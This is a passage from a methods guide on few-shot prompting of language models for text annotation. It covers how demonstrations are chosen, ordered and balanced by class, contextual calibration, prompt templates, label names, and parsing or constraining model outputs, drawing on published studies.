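$$\delta(i, j) = P(\text{correct label of } j \mid \text{example } i) - P(\text{correct label of } j)$$

If example i raises the probability for labelled transcript j from 0.55 to 0.70, its gain on j is 0.15. For a new transcript, a program finds the 13 most similar labelled transcripts and averages each candidate's gain over them. The candidates with the highest averages go into the prompt. Accuracy rose to 80.5% on the first dataset and 78.5% on the second.

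These datasets are small, and on the second the lead over random examples is about seven people. The researchers also tuned the number 13 partly on those same people. The method is also hard to use with large pools, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size. A pool of 130 texts needs about 17,000 one-example prompts, and a pool of 5,000 would need 25 million.

The same principle can produce a fixed set of examples. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, ran many random prompts on a development set, scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it, and kept the best 20 of 1,000. Prompts drawn at random from those 20 were on average 7.7 points more accurate than prompts drawn from all 1,000, over five tasks and two models from 2021 and 2022. The chosen examples were no more varied than a random selection.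 Both methods choose examples for one model, and those examples may not suit another. Peng and colleagues compared two random sets of examples and found that one did better with the smaller Llama 2 and the other with the larger.

If demonstrations work as evidence about a rule, hard cases near the boundary between two categories should also help more than clear ones. Few studies have tested this directly. Camporese and colleagues saw no marked improvement when they added cases on which their coders had disagreed. Jiang and colleagues had more success by matching hard cases to hard queries. They fine-tuned a small classifier on the pool to estimate each text's label probabilities. From the 30 texts nearest the query, they then picked eight that were close to it in both meaning and label probabilities, so an ambivalent film review was shown with other ambivalent reviews. Average accuracy rose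 from 81.55% to 83.96%. A project with enough labels to train such a classifier might do nearly as well by using it to label the texts directly.

### Copies in the pool

Suppose a campaign group persuades forty readers to send the newspaper the same letter, and one copy is in the pool with the label yes. Retrieval will put that copy first in the prompt for each of the others, and the model only has to repeat its label. If the other copies are in the test set, the score on them measures copying. The overall score overstates accuracy on the unlabelled letters only if test letters have copies in the pool more often than unlabelled letters do, which is likely when the researcher drew the pool and the test set from the same batch.

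Mishra and colleagues removed pool texts that were identical to a test text, 17 for party platforms and 48 for the Pakistan reports. Also excluding near-copies, with a similarity of 0.85 or more, changed scores by at most 0.008. Leaks from the query's own platform mattered more. All eight neighbours of the Plaid Cymru sentence name Plaid Cymru, and many neighbours of other sentences also come from the same platform as the query. Excluding examples from that platform lowered Mistral-7B's score from 0.551 to 0.483 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.524, which removed about half of the gain from retrieval. The lower scores are the ones to expect when labelling platforms that are absent from the pool.

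The pool can also differ from the texts to be labelled because it is older. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial systems that estimate how likely each label on a given list is to be the right one for a text. On one, Jev, retrieved examples added 5.9 to 11.2 points when the pool held the same number of examples for each category. On consumer complaints, with a pool from one year and test texts from the next, they added 0.05 points in one test and 2.6 in another.

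### Wrong and conflicting labels

Suppose a coder misreads the codebook and labels twelve letters "yes" because they say the council should be ashamed of itself. If the pool has 1,000 letters, a random draw of eight will rarely include any of the twelve. But the twelve resemble each other, so retrieval may select several of them, all with the same wrong label, when a new letter expresses a similar sentiment. Retrieval therefore concentrates a coder's systematic mistakes in the prompts for similar texts, where they are most likely to mislead the model.

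Bodner measured the effect of labelling errors by replacing 30% of the pool's labels with wrong but plausible ones. Jev lost 7.0 points and six other decision models lost 12.6 on average, with four of the six ending below their scores without any examples. Jev did 13.8 points worse when the wrong labels all named the same rival category than when they were spread over several. An OpenAI chat model showed the same effects on the one dataset where Bodner tested it. With only 10% of labels wrong, retrieved examples still raised Jev's score by 8.1 points. Checking a tenth of the pool by hand recovered only about one point.

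Identical texts sometimes have different labels, even in carefully built datasets. Mishra and colleagues' training data has seven such texts in the party platforms, forty in the protest articles and five in the Pakistan reports. A query that resembles one of these texts can retrieve both copies, since they are equally similar to it, and the model's answer may then depend on which copy comes first.

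### A different prompt for every text

With a fixed set, a badly chosen example affects all the letters, but a reader can look for the problem in the prompt. With retrieval, each of 10,000 letters has its own prompt, so the problem is harder to find. Suppose that one coder labelled most of the transport letters in the pool and counted only explicit requests, while another labelled most of the school letters and also counted complaints. The model will tend to judge transport letters strictly and school letters loosely, because each letter retrieves examples similar to itself. An analysis might then report that parents make more demands of the authorities than bus passengers do, when the only difference is between the two coders, and the overall accuracy score could still be high.

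If people keep adding labelled texts to the pool, a letter labelled on Monday and again on Friday may get different neighbours, so its label can change even though the letter and the instruction have not. Freezing the pool before the final run prevents this. To let others reproduce the labels, a researcher also has to keep the frozen pool, the exact version of the encoder and the rule for ordering the examples, because the prompt template alone does not determine what the model received.

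## The order and class balance of demonstrations

That record has to include the ordering rule because the same demonstrations in a different order can produce a different label. Changing the mix of categories among the demonstrations can also change the label. In the newspaper-letters prompt, the three demonstrations are labelled yes, no, yes. Yes is both the most common label and the last one before the query, and early language models tended to favour labels with either property.

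### Majority-label and recency bias

Language models tend to give the label that appears most often among the demonstrations (majority-label bias) and the label that appears nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured both biases in *Calibrate Before Use*, using GPT-2 and versions of GPT-3 with 2.7 to 175 billion parameters.

Their main test used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences split evenly between positive and negative. They put four demonstrations in each prompt, varied the number and position of the positive ones, and counted how often the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "positive". When one label outnumbered the other, the answers leaned heavily towards it. With two demonstrations of each label, the answers leaned heavily towards negative when the negative ones came last. The last demonstration could also outweigh the majority.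 When one negative demonstration followed three positive ones, the model labeled nearly 90% of the sentences negative.

Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Majority-label bias, the tendency to predict labels that appear often in the prompt, also helps explain why a single demonstration sometimes does worse than none. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that demonstration's label.

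These GPT-3 models were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Later models generally show weaker biases. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, the majority label had less influence on larger models and on instruction-tuned ones in a four-example SST-2 test. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that label imbalance among the demonstrations mattered only when it was extreme.

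The models still favoured some labels over others for reasons besides the demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz measured this bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across categories, divided by overall accuracy. The figure is 0.09 for the model in the table of 100 newspaper letters, which got 75% of the yes letters and 87.5% of the no letters right. It was at least 0.6 for every Llama 2 model with two demonstrations or none. It fell to about 0.4 with eight demonstrations, and adding more hardly lowered it.

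Commercial models still show majority-label bias, although the clearest evidence comes from images. *BiasICL* (2025) tested vision-language models on skin lesions and chest X-rays with a fixed number of examples. As the share of positive examples rose, the share of images that the models labelled positive rose almost linearly.

### Why order changes the answer

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of many sizes. On SST-2, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Larger models were less sensitive to order, but only on some tasks. Across the prompts tested, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 on SUBJ, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences.

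They found no rule for predicting a good order. One order scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% with the next smaller one. When they ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. The pattern of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, did not transfer between models either. A simple rule like "put the rare label last" is therefore not reliable across models.

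A likely cause of order sensitivity is that GPT-3, Llama and most other current models process a prompt from left to right, so the calculation for each token can use only the tokens before it. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, point out that the first of ten demonstrations therefore gets no information from the other nine, while the last can use information from all nine before it. Moving a demonstration changes its internal representation, which the model uses to label the query.

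They compared such models with the Flan-T5 family, in which every input token can use every other. Each model labelled film reviews on a five-point scale under 20 orders of the same ten demonstrations. Among the reviews on which a model's most common answer was correct, the researchers counted those that received a wrong answer under at least one order. The share was 58.4% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL. But Flan-T5-XXL was less accurate overall, as its most common answer was correct on 36.4% of all the reviews, compared with 48.3% for the Llama model.

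### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in the same direction for every text. With one SST-2 prompt, the model gave too much probability to "positive", and accepting that label only above a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 raised accuracy to 94%. Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without gold labels.

The researcher keeps the instruction and demonstrations, replaces the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and records the probability of each label. A model without bias would rate all labels as equally likely for such an input. Dividing each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the empty input removes the excess, and rescaling makes the results add up to one:

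$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid \varnothing)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,p(y' \mid \varnothing)}$$

Here p(y | x) is the probability of label y for the text x, and ∅ is the empty input. Suppose the model gives yes a probability of 0.6 and no a probability of 0.4 for the letter about the nurses' bus, but 0.7 and 0.3 for the empty input.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the letter | 0.60 | 0.40 |
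| Probability for the empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First row divided by second | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The label changes from yes to no. With two labels, the method is equivalent to moving the threshold, so the label is now yes only if the original probability of yes exceeds 0.7.

On AG News with four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across five random example sets from 10.9 points to 1.3. There was little to gain where the model was already accurate, and on SST-2 with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The choice of empty input made some difference, so Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs, though even gibberish worked well.

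Other researchers soon found limits to calibration. Lu and colleagues confirmed that it raised GPT-2's accuracy, but the differences between orders stayed large. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) found that calibration made two small GPT-3 models more stable across example sets but generally did not do so for GPT-2. It cut GPT-2's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 87.5% to 76.3%. Reif and Schwartz, who tested more tasks and newer models, found that calibration brought little or no gain and made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models.

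Reif and Schwartz proposed estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the demonstrations themselves. This worked better than using the empty input or random words from the task's own texts. The original method is a poor default because most annotation projects now use instruction-tuned models. It is worth using only if a development set shows that it helps.

Calibration also assumes that all labels are equally common. In the Bayesian account, dividing by the empty-input probability removes each label's starting weight and leaves the evidence from the text. If 20% of letters are requests, yes should have a starting weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. Multiplying the calibrated probabilities, 0.39 for yes and 0.61 for no, by 0.2 and 0.8 and rescaling gives yes a probability of 0.14.

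The method needs the probability of every label, which not every interface returns. Software that runs an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine can always report these probabilities, because the model computes them anyway. The decision models that Bodner tested are designed to return a probability for each option. For chat models on a provider's servers, whether the probabilities are available depends on the provider and the model, and can change with a new version. Zhao and colleagues got theirs from OpenAI's interface in 2021, but its current models may not return them, so a researcher has to check the documentation for the exact version. If the interface returns only text, sending the same prompt many times with random sampling switched on gives a rough estimate, at many times the cost. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the label word depends on the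 reasoning it has just written, so a single figure may not measure the bias.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured how much order matters compared with the choice of examples. For each task they drew M = 10 sets of demonstrations and put each set into P = 10 orders. If a_ij is the accuracy of set i in order j, the results fill a table with a row for each set and a column for each order. Order sensitivity is the average spread within a row, and selection sensitivity is the average spread within a column:

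$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{std}(a_{i1}, \dots, a_{iP})$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \operatorname{std}(a_{1j}, \dots, a_{Mj})$$

Li and colleagues sorted every set of examples by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten rearrangements to each sorted set, so that each column represents the same order for different examples. Each set held two examples per category, so majority-label bias did not affect the results.

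Averaged over all models and tasks, including some maths problems, the standard deviation was 0.0197 for order and 0.0225 for selection. On the classification and multiple-choice tasks alone, selection mattered only about 9% more than order. A standard deviation of 0.0197 means that the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about six percentage points, far less than the 39 points in Zhao and colleagues' most extreme case. Apart from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the models had 0.5 to 27 billion weights. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order (0.0234) than to selection (0.0198), so a recent commercial model can still be sensitive to order.

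In a few cases, order mattered much more than it did on average. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% on DBPedia across orders, but reached 63.7% with an order chosen on a development set. Most cases were closer to that of Qwen 2.5 7B on the same data, which averaged 77.4% across orders and reached 79.5% with the chosen order.

To find good orders, Li and colleagues scored up to 128 random orders on a development set and kept the best. On classification tasks, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set, and about 250 development texts worked nearly as well as 1,000. This gain is smaller than it seems, because an average order is often already close to the best one. Qwen's average order on DBPedia had 97% of the best order's accuracy. For Gemma 7B, the chosen order scored slightly below the average one (83.8% against 84.7%).

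For the 10,000 newspaper letters, trying 16 to 32 orders on 250 labelled letters takes 4,000 to 8,000 prompts. With 20 demonstrations per prompt, that is 7 to 14 million tokens, compared with 17.5 million for labelling all the letters. The search is most worthwhile for a small model whose results on the task have been erratic. It has to be repeated for a new model or task. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another.

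Lu and colleagues proposed a search that needs no development set. The model generates its own sample texts from the prompts, and the researcher picks the order whose predicted labels on them are most evenly spread, measured by entropy:

$$\text{GlobalE} = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where p_v is the share of sample texts that receive label v. The measure is highest when every label is equally common and zero when one label gets everything. It targets the commonest failure they saw, in which a bad order made the model give almost every text the same label, and it improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms over eleven datasets. It suits a project with evenly sized categories. If only 2.4% of letters are requests, the correct labelling is very uneven, and the measure would prefer an order that labels half the letters yes.

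Even the best order may not make up for a poor set of examples. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on AG News with 30 random sets of four demonstrations, using the best of the 24 possible orders for each set, and accuracy still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6%.

Order may matter less when prompts hold many examples or very relevant ones. In tests on illicit advertisements, Wu and colleagues found that order mattered most with few examples and two categories and became marginal as they added more. But in the older models that Zhao and Lu tested, accuracy still varied widely even with larger sets of examples. Lu and colleagues note that Liu, Shen and colleagues found little effect of order for GPT-3 when the examples were the query's nearest neighbours.

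Wu and colleagues also found that grouping the examples by label gave lower accuracy than mixing them. That could explain part of the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at eight demonstrations in Dwivedi and Soni's study, which presented the articles grouped by topic. Mixing the labels takes no extra work and is a sensible default when there is no development set for testing other orders. For rating scales, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes a simple check that compares demonstrations in ascending, descending and random order of their labels while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

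The order of the texts to be processed also matters when one prompt contains many of them, as in the batches of 300 survey answers that Gunes and colleagues used. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) varied the position of items with different labels within a batch. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst arrangement was at least 40 points in every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 70 points in GPT-5.4 nano. The arrangements placed labels at set positions, so shuffled batches would probably vary much less. Texts sorted by date, source or topic can come close to such an arrangement by accident, so it is a good idea to shuffle them first.

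### Equal numbers or natural proportions

When one category is rare, a researcher can show the same number of examples from each category or choose examples in their natural proportions. In TweetEval, a set of tweets labelled by emotion, optimism is the rare category, making up 8.7% of the tweets.

Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, compared prompts with randomly drawn examples to prompts with one, two or three examples of each category. They kept the total number of examples the same and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the F1 score for optimism.

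| Model | Random draw | Equal numbers, random order | Equal numbers, grouped, rarest last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

Including equal numbers of examples from each category helped all three models, though the largest gained only about a point. Grouping the examples by category, from most common to rarest, added a little more, as recency bias would predict. But across all categories and four datasets, the best order for each model beat a random order by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, and that order varied by model.

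Demonstrations with an unequal class balance can give higher accuracy than balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 reached 87.8% accuracy on Amazon reviews with four positive examples, against 83.3% with two positive and two negative. On a question-sorting task with six categories, GPT-2 did best when the demonstrations covered two of them. These results come from a 345-million-parameter model and may not hold for current models. The benefit of covering every category can also be hard to detect. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* compared three examples with six on its six-category dataset, and the difference was not statistically significant, probably because the sample was small.

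An F1 score does not show whether the model found more optimistic tweets or also mislabelled more tweets as optimistic. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) reports precision and recall separately. It tested four open-weight models on whether German tweets were criminally relevant as insults or defamation. About 13% of the 3,263 labelled tweets were. Each prompt had eight retrieved demonstrations, either four from each class or in natural proportions, with about one in eight criminally relevant.

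The share of tweets that a model labelled as criminal equals its recall times the true share of criminal tweets, divided by its precision. For the smaller Gemma model with equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, that is 0.802 × 0.13 / 0.245, or 43%. The shares in the table are approximate because the published recall and precision are averages over three orders of the demonstrations.

| Model | Recall, equal numbers | Recall, natural proportions | Share labelled criminal, equal numbers | Share labelled criminal, natural proportions |
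|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.720 | 0.614 | 21% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.802 | 0.520 | 43% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.681 | 0.316 | 27% | 8% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.854 | 0.430 | 59% | 12% |

With equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, every model found more of the criminal tweets but overstated how common they were, in one case by a factor of more than four. Natural proportions brought three of the four estimates close to the true 13%, but the models missed more of the criminal tweets. This pattern makes sense if the demonstrations act partly as evidence of how common each category is, as a random sample would. A balanced prompt would then imply that half of all tweets are criminal. The effect was weakest in Gemma 4 26B, the strongest of the four models.

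A model can estimate the share of criminal tweets well and still mislabel many tweets. EuroLLM's estimate of 12% was almost right, but its precision was 0.451 and its recall 0.430, so more than half of the tweets it flagged were harmless and it missed more than half of the criminal ones. These errors roughly cancelled out, but they may not in a subgroup or in a later year when criminal tweets are rarer, so a share estimated from model labels needs correcting against gold labels.

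Recency bias also appeared in these 2026 models. Placing the criminal examples last instead of first lowered precision in all four and raised recall in three. By the same calculation, this raised the share that Qwen labelled criminal from about 8% to 27%. When the examples had natural class proportions, their order made little difference in most models, presumably because there was only about one criminal example to move.

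Whether to use equal numbers of examples from each class or natural proportions depends on what the labels are for. Gnadt and colleagues favour equal numbers, with the criminal examples last, when someone will read every flagged tweet, because that person can tolerate false alarms and wants high recall. Macro F1, however, was higher with natural proportions for all four models, by 0.009 for Gemma 4 26B and by 0.206 for EuroLLM. A researcher who picks the prompt by macro F1 could therefore choose one that misses more of the rare cases.

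Small gains from tuning the class balance and order of demonstrations may not carry over to new data. For Gemma 4 26B, natural class proportions with the criminal example first did best in cross-validation, in which each part of the labelled data takes a turn as the test set. On 577 new tweets, the same arrangement scored 0.70, while equal numbers from each class in random order scored 0.72.

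## Template, label names and output format

After choosing and ordering the demonstrations, a researcher has to put them in a template. The template is the fixed text around each demonstration and around the query. Its words, tags and line breaks show where a letter starts and where its label goes. Here are six versions of the first demonstration from the newspaper-letters prompt.

```
Plain
    Letter: The council should repair the bridge on Mill Lane
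    before winter.
    Label: yes

Markdown
    **Example 1**
    - Letter: The council should repair the bridge ...
    - Label: yes

XML tags
    <example>
      <letter>The council should repair the bridge ...</letter>
      <label>yes</label>
    </example>

Arrow
    The council should repair the bridge ... -> yes

JSON
    {"letter": "The council should repair the bridge ...",
     "label": "yes"}

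Reason before the label
    Letter: The council should repair the bridge ...
    Reason: The writer wants the council to do something.
    Label: yes
```

Markdown is a simple notation for headings and lists, XML marks each part with a named opening and closing tag, and JSON is a data format that programs can read directly. The choice of format affects the answer because a model tends to continue the pattern it has just seen.

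A seventh version presents the demonstrations as a conversation. Developers train most current models to chat, so a prompt can show each letter as a user message and each label as the model's earlier reply. *Evaluation is all you need* (2024), a primer on annotation with open models, formats few-shot prompts this way. General instructions go in a separate opening message, and the text to be labelled comes last.

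In practice, templates often mix these forms. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a study of how German news reports frame climate change, puts the role, definition, coding rules, four positive examples, four negative examples and full article each inside its own tag. Anthropic explains in *Use XML tags*, its advice on Claude models, that tags keep the model from confusing instructions with examples.

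### Layout with and without a codebook

Early experiments suggested that these choices could make labels unreliable. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only details such as separators, spacing and capitalisation in few-shot classification prompts, and the accuracy of one Llama 2 model varied by as much as 76 points. Voronov and colleagues (2024) found that a poor template could reduce the accuracy of strong models of the time to the level of guessing, and that the best template for one model often did not suit another. In USC Information Sciences Institute's *To Howdy or Not to Howdy*, adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers. No format was best for all 11 tasks, and the prompts that asked for no particular format were the most accurate overall, by about a point.

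Çelebi and Penczynski repeated this kind of test on 2026 models with real codebooks. They wrote each prompt in markdown with headings and bullet lists, then put the same words in four other layouts: plain titles with bullets, plain titles with paragraphs, bullets without titles, and unformatted text. Four layouts on three tasks make 12 comparisons with markdown for each model. The table shows in how many of these accuracy changed significantly (p < 0.001).

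| Model | One-line definitions: better / worse | Full codebook: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

With the full codebook, 2 of the 48 layout changes made a significant difference. With one-line definitions, 12 did, half of them in the smallest model, and the same change could help in one case and hurt in another. The paper's summary is a little too strong in reporting that such changes have no significant effect on GPT 5.4. With the one-line prompts, 3 of the 12 changes tested on that model did. The significance threshold is also strict. A gain of 2.6 points on the 493 messages of the voting game did not pass it, so a layout could move accuracy by two or three points on a task of that size without appearing in the table.

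Çelebi and Penczynski also rewrote the codebooks' worked examples in five styles: markdown, XML tags, plain delimiters, arrows and chat turns. Their article reports those results in an appendix, and the numbers in its main text are for the layout of the whole prompt. The evidence that the style of the examples hardly matters is therefore more limited than the evidence on prompt layout.

Other additions did little for GPT 5.4. Padding the full codebook with irrelevant text had no significant effect, and the raw codebook, which included payment instructions and software notes, performed about as well as the cleaned one. Assigning a role such as behavioural economist made no significant difference to any of the four models when the codebook was present. A sentence naming the experiment, such as a public goods game, added about 3 points for GPT 5.4 on two of the tasks, but it gives the model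 information about the texts, so it is more than a change of format.

### Are thin prompts to blame?

Çelebi and Penczynski argue that the large effects in earlier work came from underspecified prompts, small models, or both. They take the distinction between underspecified and specified prompts from Pecher and colleagues (2026), who compared prompts of about five words, little more than the text followed by "Sentiment:", with prompts of about 25 words that named the task and the labels. With the shorter prompts, the models did little better than guessing, and any superficial change to the prompt could change the answer.

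The best evidence for this explanation is in the table. On the same texts and layouts, the smallest Qwen model reacted to half of the layout changes when it had one-line definitions and to none when it had the codebook. But the one-line prompts were already about as detailed as the 25-word prompts that Pecher and colleagues counted as well specified, so a prompt can meet that standard and still leave a small model sensitive to bullet points.

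Sclar and colleagues' results fit less well, because sensitivity to format persisted in their tests even with larger models, more demonstrations and training to follow instructions. All of those models were much weaker than GPT 5.4, so the difference may be due as much to the strength of the model as to the detail of the prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski expect that layout may still matter for researchers with short definitions and overlapping categories.

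They suggest changing a prompt's layout or wording to test it. If the labels change, the prompt probably lacks information. It is riskier to infer from stable labels that the prompt has enough information, because a model that ignores the definitions and relies on the label names will also give stable labels. In their audit, Mishra and colleagues found models doing something close to that.

### Label names carry meaning

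Models often follow the usual meaning of a familiar label name such as "protest" instead of the definition given for it. Mishra and colleagues measured this effect by replacing familiar names with neutral identifiers. They did this in their hardest case, where they had swapped the definitions of two categories but left the demonstrations labelled according to the old definitions. The scores below are weighted F1 against the new definitions.

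| Model and names | Party platforms | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, familiar names | 0.415 | 0.221 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-7B, neutral names | 0.416 | 0.480 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, familiar names | 0.433 | 0.279 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, neutral names | 0.538 | 0.454 | 0.418 |

On the protest reports, where the swapped names were "protest" and "rally", neutral names removed much of the resistance to the new definitions. They made little difference on the Pakistan reports, where the 20 retrieved demonstrations probably outweighed the names. Names are still worth keeping in an ordinary codebook, where they agree with the definitions and add information. But these results suggest caution with a category whose technical meaning differs from the everyday word, where a more exact name may help more than another sentence of definition.

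People also react to label names. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares how five open-weight models and paid annotators respond to the same rewritten instructions. Each model labelled every text 100 times under each version of the prompt, without demonstrations. For a subset of the texts and ten versions per task, ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The study compared the distribution of labels under each version with the distribution under the original wording, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

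Changes to the label set (synonyms for the labels, finer scales, and stronger or weaker category names) usually affected the models' output more than using synonyms elsewhere in the instruction or adding "please". The order of the labels in the prompt also mattered. Reversing the politeness scale produced a divergence of 0.60 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.17 for Llama 3.3 70B, the most stable of the five models overall.

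People's labels diverged more on average than the models', 0.32 against 0.22, partly because ten answers per text give a noisy distribution. But their divergence hardly depended on which change they received, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.14 for the models. The clear exception was an emotion task in which synonyms replaced the label names, where people's divergence rose to 0.44, compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for the other changes. With synonyms on this task, the models' divergence ranged from 0.35 to 0.48. Typing errors and a reversed label order generally affected people less than models, but reversing the order of the offensiveness scale still shifted the human labels by a statistically significant amount.

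In an annotation project, the gold labels depend on the category names the human coders used. Renaming a category for the model alone can therefore lower its agreement with the coders, even if both apply the names sensibly. Li and colleagues found that models matched people more closely when both had the same version of the instructions, most visibly when the versions differed in the number of steps on the scale.

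### Reading the answer

A model returns text, which a small program called a parser has to turn into a label. When Dwivedi and Soni first scored Llama 3.3 70B on news articles, their parser could not read up to 76% of the model's answers. The table gives the share of unreadable answers and the macro F1 before and after they replaced the parser.

| Demonstrations | Unreadable, first parser | Macro F1, first parser | Macro F1, second parser |
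|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

The second parser left at most 2% of answers unreadable. With five demonstrations, the choice of parser changed the score by 0.53, about twice the largest real drop that Dwivedi and Soni found for this model. The first parser failed more often as they added demonstrations, so the first set of scores made few-shot prompting look far more harmful than it was.

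Their second parser accepts an answer that is exactly a category name, and otherwise searches for a name as a whole word, ignoring case, with this pattern:

```
\b(World|Sports|Business|Science[\/\s&] *Technology)\b
```

The published explanation of the failure is inconsistent with the printed code and the token limit. The first parser, as printed, returns a category whenever its name occurs anywhere in the answer, so it would have found "World" in the wordy sample answer that it supposedly failed to parse. The label in that sample also comes after more than 20 tokens, but Dwivedi and Soni had capped answers at 20. The failures more likely came from an earlier, stricter version that accepted only a bare category name and rejected, say, a name in bold type or after the word "Category".

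The second parser can also misread answers. It takes the first category name it finds, so an answer that began "This business story from the world of sports" would count as Business whatever followed. A failure rate of zero shows only that the parser found some label in every answer. Misreading could explain part of the remaining dip at two demonstrations, but confirming this would require checking the raw answers.

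Short labels are more easily misread by a text search. A search for "no" anywhere in the text finds it in "not", "know" and "another", and a whole-word search finds it in "There is no doubt that this is a request: yes." It is safer to ask for the label in a fixed place and read only that place. Mishra and colleagues' parser reads what follows "Label:", and Anthropic recommends tags in the output for the same purpose. Çelebi and Penczynski required JSON so that a program could pick out the label without searching the text. They cite earlier work in which structured output improved classification accuracy, but they used JSON in every condition, so they couldn't test whether it helped.

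### Invalid outputs and constrained decoding

The next table gives the share of invalid outputs for Mistral-7B on Mishra and colleagues' test sets.

| In the prompt | Party platforms, 49 categories | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 6.6% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Codebook | 5.6% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Retrieved demonstrations only | 16.4% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| List and demonstrations | 4.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
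| Codebook and demonstrations | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Prompts with only demonstrations produced by far the most invalid outputs on party platforms. The eight retrieved sentences showed the model only a few of the 49 names, and it apparently made some up. Listing the names prevented most of the invalid outputs, and adding definitions prevented a few more. On the other two datasets, a handful of demonstrations already showed most of the labels a text was likely to need.

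Fewer invalid outputs did not mean better labels. On party platforms, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 fell from 0.555 with demonstrations alone to 0.519 when the prompt also listed the labels. The full list probably led the model to choose labels outside the few in the neighbouring examples more often. The rate of invalid outputs also depends heavily on the model. In the audit with reassigned definitions, Gemma-7B gave invalid answers for 43.5% of 200 platform sentences and Llama 3 8B for 0.5%.

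Constrained decoding makes invalid outputs impossible. At each step, the software discards every word piece that could not continue a valid label and picks the most likely of the rest. Suppose that, for the letter about the nurses' bus, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60 as the first word, "no" 0.25 and "yes" 0.15. Constrained decoding would output "no" instead of starting a sentence with "The". In the data file, that "no" would look the same as one with a probability of 0.99.

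The gains from constrained decoding are small. On party platforms, with only demonstrations in the prompt, it turned all of Mistral-7B's invalid answers (16.4% of the total) into valid labels, but weighted F1 changed by only −0.002. The extra correct labels raise recall, while the extra wrong ones lower precision. If weighted F1 behaves roughly like an F1 pooled over all categories, about a quarter of the forced labels were correct. The sentences that produced invalid answers were probably hard to classify.

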